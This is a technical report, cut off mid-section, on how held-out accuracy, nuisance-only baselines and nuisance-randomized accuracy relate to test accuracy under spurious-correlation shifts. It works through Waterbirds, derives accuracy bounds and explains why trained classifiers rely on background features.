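# Held-out accuracy, nuisance-only samples and test accuracy under distribution shift

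## The four accuracies and the samples they are measured on

Supervised classification means predicting a label from an input after training on labelled examples. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They set aside part of the labelled data, train the model on the rest, and measure the fraction of the set-aside samples it labels correctly. These samples come from the same source as the training samples, so held-out accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on new data from that source, but it may be a poor estimate for data from elsewhere. Classifiers often rely on a feature that happened to accompany the label in the training data, such as the background of a photograph or the mark a hospital's scanner leaves on an X-ray, and they fail when it no longer does.

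In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a much-used artificial dataset, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The scenes show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule that uses only the background is therefore right on about 95% of the training images.

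The bird's type is the *label*, $y$, and the whole image is the *input*, $x$. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) call a feature *semantic* when it has the same relationship with the label in every setting of the task, as a bird's shape does. A *nuisance*, $z$, is a feature whose relationship with the label can differ between settings, such as the background. The *training distribution*, $p_{tr}$, is the population that both the training and held-out data come from. The *shifted test distribution*, $p_{te}$, is a population with a different relationship between bird type and background. A *spurious correlation* is a relationship between input and label that holds in $p_{tr}$ but may not hold in $p_{te}$.

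Nothing in the images identifies the background as the nuisance, so someone has to decide that from knowledge of the task. For a person who will only ever see pictures from the original source, though, the background is good evidence. Terms also vary between papers. "Shortcut feature", "spurious attribute" and "artifact" all mean roughly the same thing, while *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) uses "nuisance" for inputs unrelated to the label and "spurious cue" for what this report calls a nuisance.

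### Overfitting and shift

A trained classifier can be scored on the images used to fit it, on held-out images from the same distribution, and on images from the shifted distribution. A drop in accuracy from the training images to the held-out images is overfitting, which means the model learned peculiarities of the training images that do not recur in fresh samples from the same distribution. A further drop on the shifted images means the model relied on a real regularity of the training distribution, which recurs in held-out samples but no longer holds when the distribution changes.

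*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show why held-out data cannot detect the second kind of failure. A small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when location no longer goes with shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answer on every held-out picture, so more of these pictures would not help to choose between the rules. They would detect memorization, because a network that had only memorized the training pictures would fail on them.

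In practice the two gaps can overlap, because some of the error that appears after a shift comes from overfitting confined to small groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of minimizing average loss on the training data. The network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. It had fitted the rare combinations in a way that generalized poorly to new examples of them. This barely lowered the held-out average because rare combinations have little weight in it.

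A fall in accuracy after a change of data need not involve a nuisance either. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Keeping only the easiest candidate images restored the old scores almost exactly, which suggests that the new images were slightly harder. The gap between held-out and shifted accuracy measures dependence on the nuisance only if the nuisance's relationship with the label is all that changed.

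### The nuisance-varying family

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, turn that condition into a definition. Their *nuisance-varying family* is a set of distributions of the form

$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid y, z),$$

where $D$ is an index that says which setting the data come from. The formula works as a recipe for making a picture. Draw the type of bird, $p(y)$. Given the bird, draw a background, $p_D(z \mid y)$. Given both, produce the image, $p(x \mid y, z)$. Only the middle factor carries the index $D$, so only it changes. Waterbirds are equally common in every setting, and a waterbird in front of a forest looks the same in every setting; what differs is how often one turns up there. The definition also requires that every background has some chance of appearing with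 every label.

A model can therefore be exactly right about the training distribution and wrong about another member of the family. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an image, $p_D(y \mid x)$, is proportional to $p(y)\sum_z p_D(z \mid y)\,p(x \mid y, z)$, and the factor $p_D(z \mid y)$ changes between members of the family.

When the nuisance has two values and behaves symmetrically in the two classes, a member of the family can be described by its *agreement rate* $\rho$ alone. This is the share of samples in which the nuisance takes the value that usually accompanied the label in training. Waterbirds has $\rho = 0.95$ in its training data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues re-split the same images so that $\rho$ is 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which describes a training method for such data, calls waterbirds on water and landbirds on land the *majority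 groups*, and the two mismatched combinations the *minority groups*.

Among all these distributions, the one with no relationship at all between nuisance and label serves as a reference point. Puli, Zhang and colleagues call it the *nuisance-randomized distribution* and define it as

$$p_{\perp}(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_{tr}(z)\; p(x \mid y, z).$$

Backgrounds now appear at their overall training frequencies, independently of the bird. With two equally common classes, this corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$.

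Many real shifts fall outside the family. One example is the new ImageNet test set, where the photographs themselves are harder. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports another, in which the mix of bird species inside the minority group of Waterbirds changes. This alters $p(x \mid y, z)$ without changing the backgrounds. Most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the group where a model does worst). A change in label frequencies also doesn't fit the family's definition, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues show how to correct for it when the new frequencies are known.

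### What each accuracy scores

Let $f$ be a model trained on full inputs from the training distribution, and let $T(x)$ be a *nuisance-only sample*, which is an input with its semantic features removed, such as a Waterbirds image with the bird painted out. Puli, Joshi and colleagues formally require that $T(x)$ carry no further information about the semantic features once the nuisance is known. A separate model, $g$, is trained on these samples.

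| Accuracy | Model scored | Samples | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, $\Pr_{tr}[f(x)=y]$ | $f$, trained on full inputs | Unused full inputs from the training distribution | How well will the model do on more data of the same kind? |
| Nuisance-only, $\Pr_{tr}[g(T(x))=y]$ | $g$, trained on nuisance-only samples | Unused nuisance-only samples from the training distribution | How well can one guess the label without the semantic features? |
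| Nuisance-randomized, $\Pr_{\perp}[f(x)=y]$ | $f$ | Full inputs from the nuisance-randomized distribution | How well does the model do when the nuisance tells it nothing about the label? |
| Shifted test, $\Pr_{te}[f(x)=y]$ | $f$ | Full inputs from a particular shifted distribution | How well does the model do under that new relationship? |

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test, and the classes are equally common. A model that uses only the background scores 90% on held-out data, 50% on nuisance-randomized data and 10% on the shifted test. A model that uses only shape and is right 85% of the time scores 85% on all three. If $g$ learns the background rule, nuisance-only accuracy is 90% in both cases, because it does not involve $f$.

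Published labels for these accuracies can differ from those in the table. In the official Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land. Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy separately in each group and then average with the group proportions of the *training* data, so their "average test accuracy" is a held-out accuracy in the table's sense. Averaging over the same images within each class, then weighting the classes by how common they are, would give a nuisance-randomized accuracy. Where no balanced images exist, one can estimate it by weighting held-out samples so that nuisance and label become independent.

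Shifted test accuracy depends on the shifted distribution, so quoting it without naming that distribution is nearly meaningless. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a handful of examples, has background noise as the nuisance and reports accuracy without a shift, under an ordinary shift and under a harder one. In the harder shift, a sound's background matches that of examples from a *wrong* class more often than in the ordinary one. Accuracy falls from each condition to the next.

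### Two uses of nuisance-only samples

Training a separate model on nuisance-only samples measures the dataset. The practice is best established in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on only the hypotheses from ten datasets to test whether they could beat a guess based on label frequencies alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*: choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting both the training and test sets down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and testing it on the reduced test set.

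A high score shows that the dataset is partly solvable in an unintended way, but a low score shows much less. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the two words together reveal the label. A model that sees both sentences can then score perfectly without understanding either sentence, while a model that sees only one cannot exploit the code words. In a more extreme version, the code words are the whole input, and a model that sees both can still get every label right, although a model that sees only one can do no better than chance.

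Even a high partial-input score does not show whether the full-input model relies on the partial input alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model had answered correctly and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Full-input models still used the context, despite the strong signal in the rest of the input. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found more mixed results across ten datasets, with reliance on the partial input depending on the task and the data.

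The other use of nuisance-only samples is to probe $f$ itself by running it on them. Elazar and colleagues point out that this seemingly more direct test is confounded, because $f$ was not trained on such truncated inputs. Its outputs may therefore reflect how unusual the inputs are as much as its usual behavior.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used background-only images for both training and testing, on a nine-class subset of ImageNet where random guessing gives 11%. Models trained on backgrounds alone reached roughly 40 to 50%, so the backgrounds held a good deal of information about the label. Ordinary models pre-trained on ImageNet scored only 12 to 21% on images in which background tiles covered the object. The next comparison shows that these models use backgrounds more than those low scores suggest.

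### Keeping the object and randomizing the nuisance

A nuisance-randomized sample keeps its semantic features. In the "Mixed-Rand" images of Xiao and colleagues, for example, the object is pasted onto a background from a randomly chosen class, so a model that classifies by the object can get every image right. A nuisance-only sample has no semantic features for that model to use.

Pasting an object onto a new background itself lowers accuracy, so Xiao and colleagues also made "Mixed-Same" images, which put the object on a different background from its own class. They measured the effect of the background's class signal as the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, where the background is randomized. One pre-trained model scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Randomizing the background accounts for only 6 points of the roughly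 20-point drop, since the other 14 appeared even when the background came from the object's class. Comparing the original images directly with Mixed-Rand would have overstated the model's dependence on backgrounds more than threefold.

Models can also rank in opposite order on the two kinds of sample. That model scored 17.8% on backgrounds alone. Another scored 11.9%, barely above chance, but lost 11.9 points between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, about twice the first model's loss. Someone relying on the background-only probe would have picked the wrong model as the more dependent on backgrounds.

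Elazar and colleagues apply the same swapping idea to sentence pairs, but in the opposite direction. They keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one from another example, so the model still sees two ordinary sentences. The right answer should then become "neutral". In a hand check of 50 such pairs per dataset, including other tasks with their own default answers, the right answer changed as expected in 92 to 100% of cases. A model that still answers "entailment" or "contradiction" after the swap was probably using the hypothesis alone.

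## Theory: what held-out accuracy says about a shifted test set

Held-out accuracy is often the only evidence a person has when deciding whether to trust a classifier in a new setting. A few lines of algebra show how far it limits accuracy after a shift in the simplest case, where the nuisance has two values, the two labels are equally common, and the nuisance agrees with the label at the same rate $\rho$ for both labels. The running example has $\rho = 0.9$ in training and $\rho = 0.1$ at test.

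### Accuracy is a straight line in the agreement rate

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the majority group and $c$ its accuracy on the minority group. For a member of the nuisance-varying family with agreement rate $\rho$, the overall accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(\rho) = \sum_{y} p(y) \sum_{z} p_\rho(z \mid y)\; \Pr[f(x) = y \mid y, z].$$

The last factor depends only on the model and on $p(x \mid y, z)$, which all members of the family share. The model's accuracy on waterbirds in front of a forest is therefore the same number in every setting. Only $p_\rho(z \mid y)$ changes, and it equals $\rho$ for a matched pair and $1 - \rho$ for a mismatched one. Collecting the matched and mismatched terms gives

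$$\text{acc}(\rho) = \rho a + (1 - \rho) c.$$

This is a straight line with slope $a - c$. It equals $c$ at $\rho = 0$, $a$ at $\rho = 1$, and the nuisance-randomized accuracy, $(a + c)/2$, at $\rho = 0.5$. Going from $\rho = 0.9$ to $\rho = 0.1$ lowers accuracy by $0.8(a - c)$, which is zero for a model that does equally well in both groups. The derivation assumes that label frequencies stay the same across settings. They don't need to be equal here, but equality matters for the nuisance-only bound below.

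Held-out accuracy is one point on the line, and one point does not determine a slope. Suppose it is 91%. Then

$$0.9a + 0.1c = 0.91,$$

which is one equation in two unknowns. Since neither accuracy can exceed 1, $a$ must lie between 0.9 and 1, and $c$ between 0.1 and 1. If the model gets the whole majority group right, then $c = 0.1$, and accuracy at $\rho = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. If it gets the whole minority group right, then $a = 0.9$, and accuracy at $\rho = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.99$. A model with 91% held-out accuracy can therefore score anywhere from 19% to 99% on the shifted test set.

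The 19% model classifies by background on every image except a tenth of the mismatched ones, where it gets the bird right. The 99% model is stranger because all its mistakes are on birds in their usual surroundings, but the held-out score does not rule it out.

The same calculation for other scores shows how high held-out accuracy has to be before it guarantees much:

| Held-out accuracy at $\rho = 0.9$ | Lowest possible minority-group accuracy | Possible accuracy at $\rho = 0.5$ | Possible accuracy at $\rho = 0.1$ |
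|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 50–94.4% | 10–98.9% |
| 91% | 10% | 55–95% | 19–99% |
| 95% | 50% | 75–97.2% | 55–99.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 95–99.4% | 91–99.9% |

In the right-hand column, the error rate ranges from one ninth to nine times the held-out error. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy after this shift would require a held-out accuracy of about 98.9%.

Held-out accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order. For example, a model that classifies all of the majority group and half of the minority group correctly could score 95% on held-out data, while a second model scores 91% in both groups. The first model is more accurate only when $\rho$ is above 0.82, and at $\rho = 0.1$ it scores 55% while the second still scores 91%.

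A second point would determine the line. If the model with 91% held-out accuracy also had a nuisance-randomized accuracy of 80%, the slope would be $(0.91 - 0.80)/0.4 = 0.275$, and accuracy at $\rho = 0.1$ would be 69%. Measuring that second point requires data in which someone has recorded or estimated the nuisance, which a later section on reweighting covers.

### The bound from nuisance-only accuracy

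The range is so wide in this example because the minority group is only a tenth of the held-out data, so a model can fail on nearly all of it with little effect on its accuracy. Nuisance-only accuracy, $B$, measures how small that group is. If the labels are equally common and $\rho$ is at least 0.5, the best guess from the nuisance alone is the label it usually accompanies, which is correct for a fraction $\rho$ of the samples. If the nuisance-only samples keep all of the nuisance and none of the semantic features, and the model trained on them learns this rule, then $B = \rho$ and the minority group is the remaining $1 - B$ of the held-out data.

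Write $H$ for held-out accuracy. The held-out error is the sum of the errors in the two groups, so it is at least as large as the minority group's contribution:

$$1 - H = B(1 - a) + (1 - B)(1 - c) \;\ge\; (1 - B)(1 - c).$$

Dividing by $1 - B$ gives a bound on the minority-group error:

$$1 - c \;\le\; \frac{1 - H}{1 - B}.$$

At 91% held-out accuracy and $B = 0.9$, the minority-group error can be as high as 90%. At the same held-out accuracy and $B = 0.6$, it can't exceed 22.5%, because the minority group is now 40% of the data and a higher error there would bring held-out accuracy below 91%. On a test set with $\rho = 0.1$, this change in $B$ alone raises the guaranteed accuracy from 19% to about 80%.

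The bound is useful only when held-out accuracy exceeds nuisance-only accuracy. If $H = B$, the right-hand side is 1, and the model may be wrong on every minority sample. A model that uses only the background has $H = B$, but a model that uses only shape could have the same held-out accuracy, so $H = B$ does not show that a model relies on the background.

In practice $B$ comes from a trained model and imperfect samples, so it can end up above or below $\rho$. Traces of the bird left in the "background-only" images push $B$ above $\rho$, which makes the bound looser than necessary but still valid. If the editing destroys part of the background, or the nuisance-only model is too weak to learn the rule, $B$ falls below $\rho$ and the bound becomes too optimistic. A low nuisance-only score is therefore riskier to trust than a high one.

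The bound also relies heavily on the assumption of equal agreement rates. Suppose 1% of the images in each class have snow in the background, and the model gets all of those wrong and every other image right. Snow is equally common in both classes, so nuisance-only accuracy is 50%, and held-out accuracy is 99%. The bound would imply an error of at most 2% on any minority group. Yet on a test set in which 99% of the images in each class have snow, the model's accuracy is 1%. This test set belongs to the nuisance-varying family because only the frequency of snow given the label has changed, but a single agreement rate cannot describe that change.

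Part of the bound holds without any of these assumptions. Any nuisance-only model gets a share $1 - B$ of the held-out samples wrong, and the full model's error on those samples is at most $(1 - H)/(1 - B)$. The assumptions are needed for the further claim that such samples will be more common after a shift.

### The general form

Learning theorists have a more general version of the argument, which replaces the agreement rate with a ratio of probabilities. Let $w$ be the largest factor by which the shift multiplies the probability of any case. Every error the model makes then becomes at most $w$ times as frequent, so

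$$\text{error}_{te} \;\le\; w \cdot \text{error}_{tr}.$$

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) prove the inequality in this plain form in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*. In a nuisance-varying family, the ratio reduces to $p_{te}(z \mid y)/p_{tr}(z \mid y)$. In the running example, it is $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for matched pairs and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for mismatched ones, so $w = 9$. A 9% held-out error therefore limits test error to at most 81%, which gives the same 19% floor on test accuracy as before. In the snow example, $w = 0.99/0.01 = 99$, and the bound correctly allows a test error of 99%.

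*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) gives an earlier and broader bound on the loss on a target distribution. It uses a family of divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, indexed by a number $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the bound becomes the one above. Smaller values of $\alpha$ use an average of the ratio instead of its maximum, which helps when a very rare case makes the maximum enormous. In the running example, $\alpha = 2$ gives an error of at most 85%, slightly looser than 81%.

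Mansour and colleagues also show that their bound is almost tight. For any classifier that makes some mistakes, they build a target distribution by raising the probability of the misclassified inputs by a constant factor and lowering the probability of the rest. The classifier's error on this distribution nearly reaches the bound. In the worst case of the straight-line formula, too, all the mistakes are on inputs that the shift makes more likely.

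Both papers assume that the same labelling function applies before and after the shift. A nuisance-varying family breaks this assumption, because the most probable label for an ambiguous picture can change with the frequency of the backgrounds. The inequality still holds if $w$ compares the probabilities of input and label together instead of inputs alone.

If the agreement rates need not be equal, the straight line becomes a plane. An appendix to *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) works out this case for a model that predicts whether a patient is sick, where the shifting variable is whether a doctor orders a laboratory test. Expected loss is linear in the probability that a sick patient gets the test and the probability that a healthy patient does. The worst permitted shift lowers the probability for sick patients and raises it for healthy ones,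 which pushes towards reversing the correlation, much as going from $\rho = 0.9$ to $\rho = 0.1$ does.

Given more than a single score, one can look for a particular model's worst case. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets the user choose which conditional distribution may change, then finds the subpopulation of a given size with the highest expected loss. If the user lets the distribution of backgrounds given labels change, with $\rho = 0.9$ and the size set to 10%, the method would select the minority group whenever the model does worse on that group in both classes.

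*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) treats the reverse problem. It fixes an acceptable loss and estimates the smallest subpopulation size at which the model's loss is still guaranteed to stay within that limit. A held-out accuracy of 91% alone guarantees an error of at most 22.5% only for groups that make up at least 40% of the data. Knowing how the loss varies across the population can improve this guarantee. The paper's certificate weakens as the subpopulation shrinks, and the paper conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental.

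### Why training data cannot identify the nuisance

So far the model has been fixed and the uncertainty has been about its two group accuracies. Choosing a better learning algorithm does not avoid the problem in general, because Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find the semantic feature and ignore the nuisance from inputs and labels alone. For any learning algorithm, there is a nuisance-varying family where some predictor is 90% accurate on every member, yet the algorithm, trained on data from one member, does no better than chance on another.

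The proof uses only two binary features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Conditionally on $y$, a semantic feature equals $y$ with probability 0.9, and a nuisance independently equals $y$ with probability $\rho$. The input is the pair $(x_1, x_2)$. In world A, $x_1$ is the semantic feature and $x_2$ is the nuisance, and in world B they are swapped. Each world is a nuisance-varying family, with one member for each value of $\rho$.

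Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ in the training data. Then both features agree with the label 90% of the time and are independent of each other given the label. The two worlds produce the same distribution of inputs and labels, so no amount of training data is enough to tell which world it came from.

The two features match each other in 82% of these samples, and then the label almost always matches them too. In the other 18% they conflict, and the label is equally likely to side with either. A predictor that follows the features when they match is therefore right 90% of the time whatever it does in the two kinds of conflict, and no predictor can do better. That leaves four predictors tied for the best held-out accuracy. With four possible inputs and two possible answers to each, there are only 16 predictors altogether. Puli, Joshi and colleagues list the accuracy of all 16 in world A at $\rho = 0$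 and $\rho = 1$, and the straight-line formula supplies the accuracy at $\rho = 0.9$:

| Predictor in world A | How many | Held-out, $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer $x_1$ | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answer $x_2$ | 1 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer +1 if either feature is +1, or only if both are | 2 | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| Always give the same answer | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
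| Answer by whether the features match | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow $x_1$ in a conflict, otherwise give a fixed answer | 2 | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| Follow $x_2$ in a conflict, otherwise give a fixed answer | 2 | 50% | 55% | 5% |
| Reverse one of the "either" and "both" rules | 2 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Answer the opposite of $x_1$ | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Answer the opposite of $x_2$ | 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

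In world A, only "answer $x_1$" beats 50% at both ends of the range of $\rho$, and by symmetry only "answer $x_2$" does so in world B. "Answer $x_1$" has zero accuracy in world B at $\rho = 0$, where $x_1$ is a nuisance that always disagrees with the label. So any predictor the algorithm returns does no better than chance on some test distribution in at least one of the worlds. Because the training data fit both worlds, the algorithm cannot use them to determine which world it is in.

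Randomizing the predictions does not help. To beat chance in both worlds, the predictor would have to contradict two matching features more often than it follows them at $\rho = 0$, and do the reverse at $\rho = 1$. The result changes little if $\rho$ is slightly above 0. The definition in the previous section excludes $\rho = 0$ by giving every nuisance value a nonzero probability with every label, but at $\rho = 0.01$ a predictor that follows the nuisance still gets only 1% right.

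*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) independently reaches the same conclusion with an asymmetrical example, in which one feature predicts the label more strongly than the other. The data mix two environments in equal parts, with no record of which environment each sample came from. Overall, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the other 85% of the time. The 75% feature could be stable, while the other agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or the 85% feature could be stable, while the other agrees 70% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The mixed data are identical in both cases, so neither the stronger nor the weaker feature is a safe choice.

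One experiment tested this on two datasets of coloured handwritten digits, with shape as the stable feature in one and colour in the other. Ordinary training reached about 86% accuracy on both training sets, but on the shifted test sets it reached 14.5% where shape was stable and 80.1% where colour was. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from an ordinary model's behaviour, showed the opposite pattern, with 67.2% where shape was stable and 17.8% where colour was. Each method has a built-in preference for one kind of feature and does well when that kind happens to be stable.

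Pagnoni and colleagues prove that any task efficiently learnable without a shift remains learnable with one, though the number of samples needed grows polynomially with $w$. Their guarantee is compatible with these results because it assumes a fixed labelling function. Under that assumption, more data can push the held-out error as close to zero as one likes, so $w$ times that error can also be made small. In the two-feature example, the held-out error can never fall below 10% because the features don't determine the label. Multiplying 10% by 9 gives a bound of 90%, which more data can't improve.

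### What breaks the tie

Extra information can show which feature is stable. In the example of Lin and colleagues, if we know which of the two environments each observation came from, we can identify the stable feature because it agrees with the label equally often in both environments, while the other feature does not. When the environments are not recorded, Lin and colleagues propose using side information, such as the time or place of each observation, and derive the conditions under which this is enough. Unlabelled inputs are a poor substitute because, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out in its study of algorithms that choose which examples a person should label, stable and spurious features are equally useful for modelling the inputs.

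Finding the stable feature may still be hard with several environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a manageable number of samples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve another problem assumed to be hard. The environments also have to differ enough. In one class of shifts in the paper, halving the separation between environments quadruples the number of samples needed.

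Nuisance-only samples bring in outside knowledge of another kind. To make them, a person has to blank out $x_1$ in world A and $x_2$ in world B. The nuisance-only accuracy is 90% either way, so it does not identify the nuisance. The person has already done that when deciding what to remove. Nuisance-only samples also do not rescue the bound in this example, because held-out accuracy and nuisance-only accuracy are both 90%. They do allow a direct comparison of the majority and minority groups, which distinguishes "answer $x_1$" from "answer $x_2$".

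### Features that mix the label and the nuisance

If the nuisance is known, a simple remedy is to break its link with the label in the training data and train on the result. In this nuisance-randomized distribution, the nuisance alone does not predict the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues show that a model trained there can still use the nuisance when a single feature depends on both the label and the nuisance. The brightness of a patch on a chest X-ray, for instance, might depend on both the disease and the scanner's exposure setting.

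In their example the label is a number, and the input has two features:

$$x_1 = y - z + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = y + z + \text{noise}.$$

The nuisance follows the label according to $z = ky + \text{noise}$, where $k$ varies across the family and the two are independent when $k = 0$. Substituting for $z$ gives $x_1 = (1 - k)y + \text{noise}$. When $k = 0$, a high value of $x_1$ is evidence of a high label, and a model trained on nuisance-randomized data will rightly use it. This relationship reverses once $k$ exceeds 1, so at $k = 2$ a high $x_1$ is evidence of a *low* label. The second feature's relationship to the label reverses once $k$ falls below $-1$. If $k$ moves far enough from zero in either direction, the model predicts worse than one that ignores the input.

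A binary example shows the effect on accuracy. Let $y$ and $z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the only input be $x = y + 2z + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with standard deviation 2. Under the nuisance-randomized distribution, the best rule predicts $y$ from the sign of $x$. When $z$ matches $y$, the average of $x$ is $3y$, and the rule is right 93% of the time. When $z$ opposes $y$, the average is $-y$, and the rule is right only 31% of the time. Accuracy is therefore 62% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 31% at $\rho = 0$. The classifier fails at $\rho = 0$ even though nuisance-only accuracy in the randomized data is at chance, 50%.

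This is consistent with the earlier bound, which allows a minority-group error of up to 76% here. It also shows that a chance-level score on nuisance-only samples does not prove that the full model ignores the nuisance.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues detect the problem by checking whether knowing the exact nuisance would improve the prediction. In the binary example it would, since subtracting $2z$ from $x$ leaves the label plus noise. They therefore look for an *uncorrelating* summary of the input, $r(x)$, which makes $y$ and $z$ independent given $r(x)$ under the nuisance-randomized distribution. Once $r(x)$ is known, also knowing $z$ does not improve the prediction of $y$. In their two-feature example, $x_1 + x_2$ is uncorrelating because $z$ cancels and leaves $2y$ plus noise. The binary example has no second feature that could cancel $z$.

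On every member of the family, a model that predicts the label from an uncorrelating summary and is fitted on nuisance-randomized data does at least as well as one that ignores the input. This guarantee is about the log-likelihood of the labels and does not translate directly into accuracy. Among uncorrelating summaries, one that carries the most information about the label under the nuisance-randomized distribution is best for every member at once.

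The later definition by Puli, Joshi and colleagues rules out this difficulty by assuming that the semantic features can be recovered exactly from the input, as when the outline of a bird is fully visible against any background. Under that assumption, the best predictor for nuisance-randomized data depends only on the semantic features, and its accuracy stays the same however the backgrounds change. The assumption is reasonable for a bird pasted onto a scene, but much less reasonable for an X-ray in which the scanner's settings alter every pixel that shows the disease.

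## Why trained models rely on the nuisance

In the running example, a model with 91% held-out accuracy could score anywhere from 19% to 99% once the background correlation reverses. Models trained in the ordinary way often score in the lower part of such ranges, partly because the nuisance is useful evidence on the training distribution. But models also rely on the nuisance where it is unnecessary, which is harder to explain.

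### Where the nuisance adds information

ERM minimizes average loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that outputs the true training probabilities, $p_{tr}(y \mid x)$, has the lowest possible average loss. If the nuisance changes those probabilities, the best model for the training distribution uses the nuisance.

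Suppose a blurry photograph gives a measurement of the bird's shape, $s = y + \text{noise}$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The sign of $s$ gives the right label 84% of the time against any background. The background $z$ agrees with the label 90% of the time, independently of the noise. By Bayes' rule, the two pieces of evidence add up:

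$$\ln \frac{p_{tr}(y=+1 \mid s, z)}{p_{tr}(y=-1 \mid s, z)} = 2s + z \ln 9.$$

The sign of this sum predicts the label correctly on 98% of the majority group and 46% of the minority group. Its held-out accuracy is 93%, compared with 84% for shape alone and 90% for background alone. At $\rho = 0.1$, the same rule's accuracy falls to 51%, while shape alone stays at 84%. A nuisance can improve held-out accuracy even when it is the weaker feature. If the background agreed with the label only 60% of the time, the best rule would still use it and gain about half a percentage point.

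Minimising cross-entropy can favour using the nuisance even when doing so doesn't improve held-out accuracy. In the two-feature example behind the impossibility theorem, four predictors all have 90% held-out accuracy. A model that uses one feature has an average cross-entropy of at least 0.33, but a model that uses both can reach 0.18, because it can assign a probability near 1 to one label when the features match and equal probability to each label when they conflict.

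*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression between test loss and reliance on the nuisance, so relying on the nuisance can improve performance on the training distribution. The paper measures this reliance by the covariance between the true label and the model's output on an input that keeps the background but not the original object.

### Where the semantic feature would be enough

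All of this applies only when the semantic feature leaves some doubt about the label. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, so the true probabilities depend on the bird alone. The best possible model therefore ignores the background in every setting, but networks trained on Waterbirds still use it.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show why it is puzzling that trained models rely on the nuisance. A linear classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and predicts the sign. The *margin* of a sample with label $y = \pm 1$ is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident in that prediction. If some weights classify every training sample correctly, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, can keep reducing cross-entropy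 by making the weights larger. Their direction approaches that of the *max-margin* solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training sample a margin of at least 1.

Now let the input have only two numbers, a semantic feature equal to $y$ and a nuisance equal to $Bz$, where $B$ sets the nuisance's scale. Matched samples require $w_y + B w_z \ge 1$, and mismatched samples require $w_y - B w_z \ge 1$. Adding these inequalities gives $w_y \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is $w_y = 1$ and $w_z = 0$. The nuisance gets no weight as long as the training data contain some mismatched samples, however strong the correlation is.

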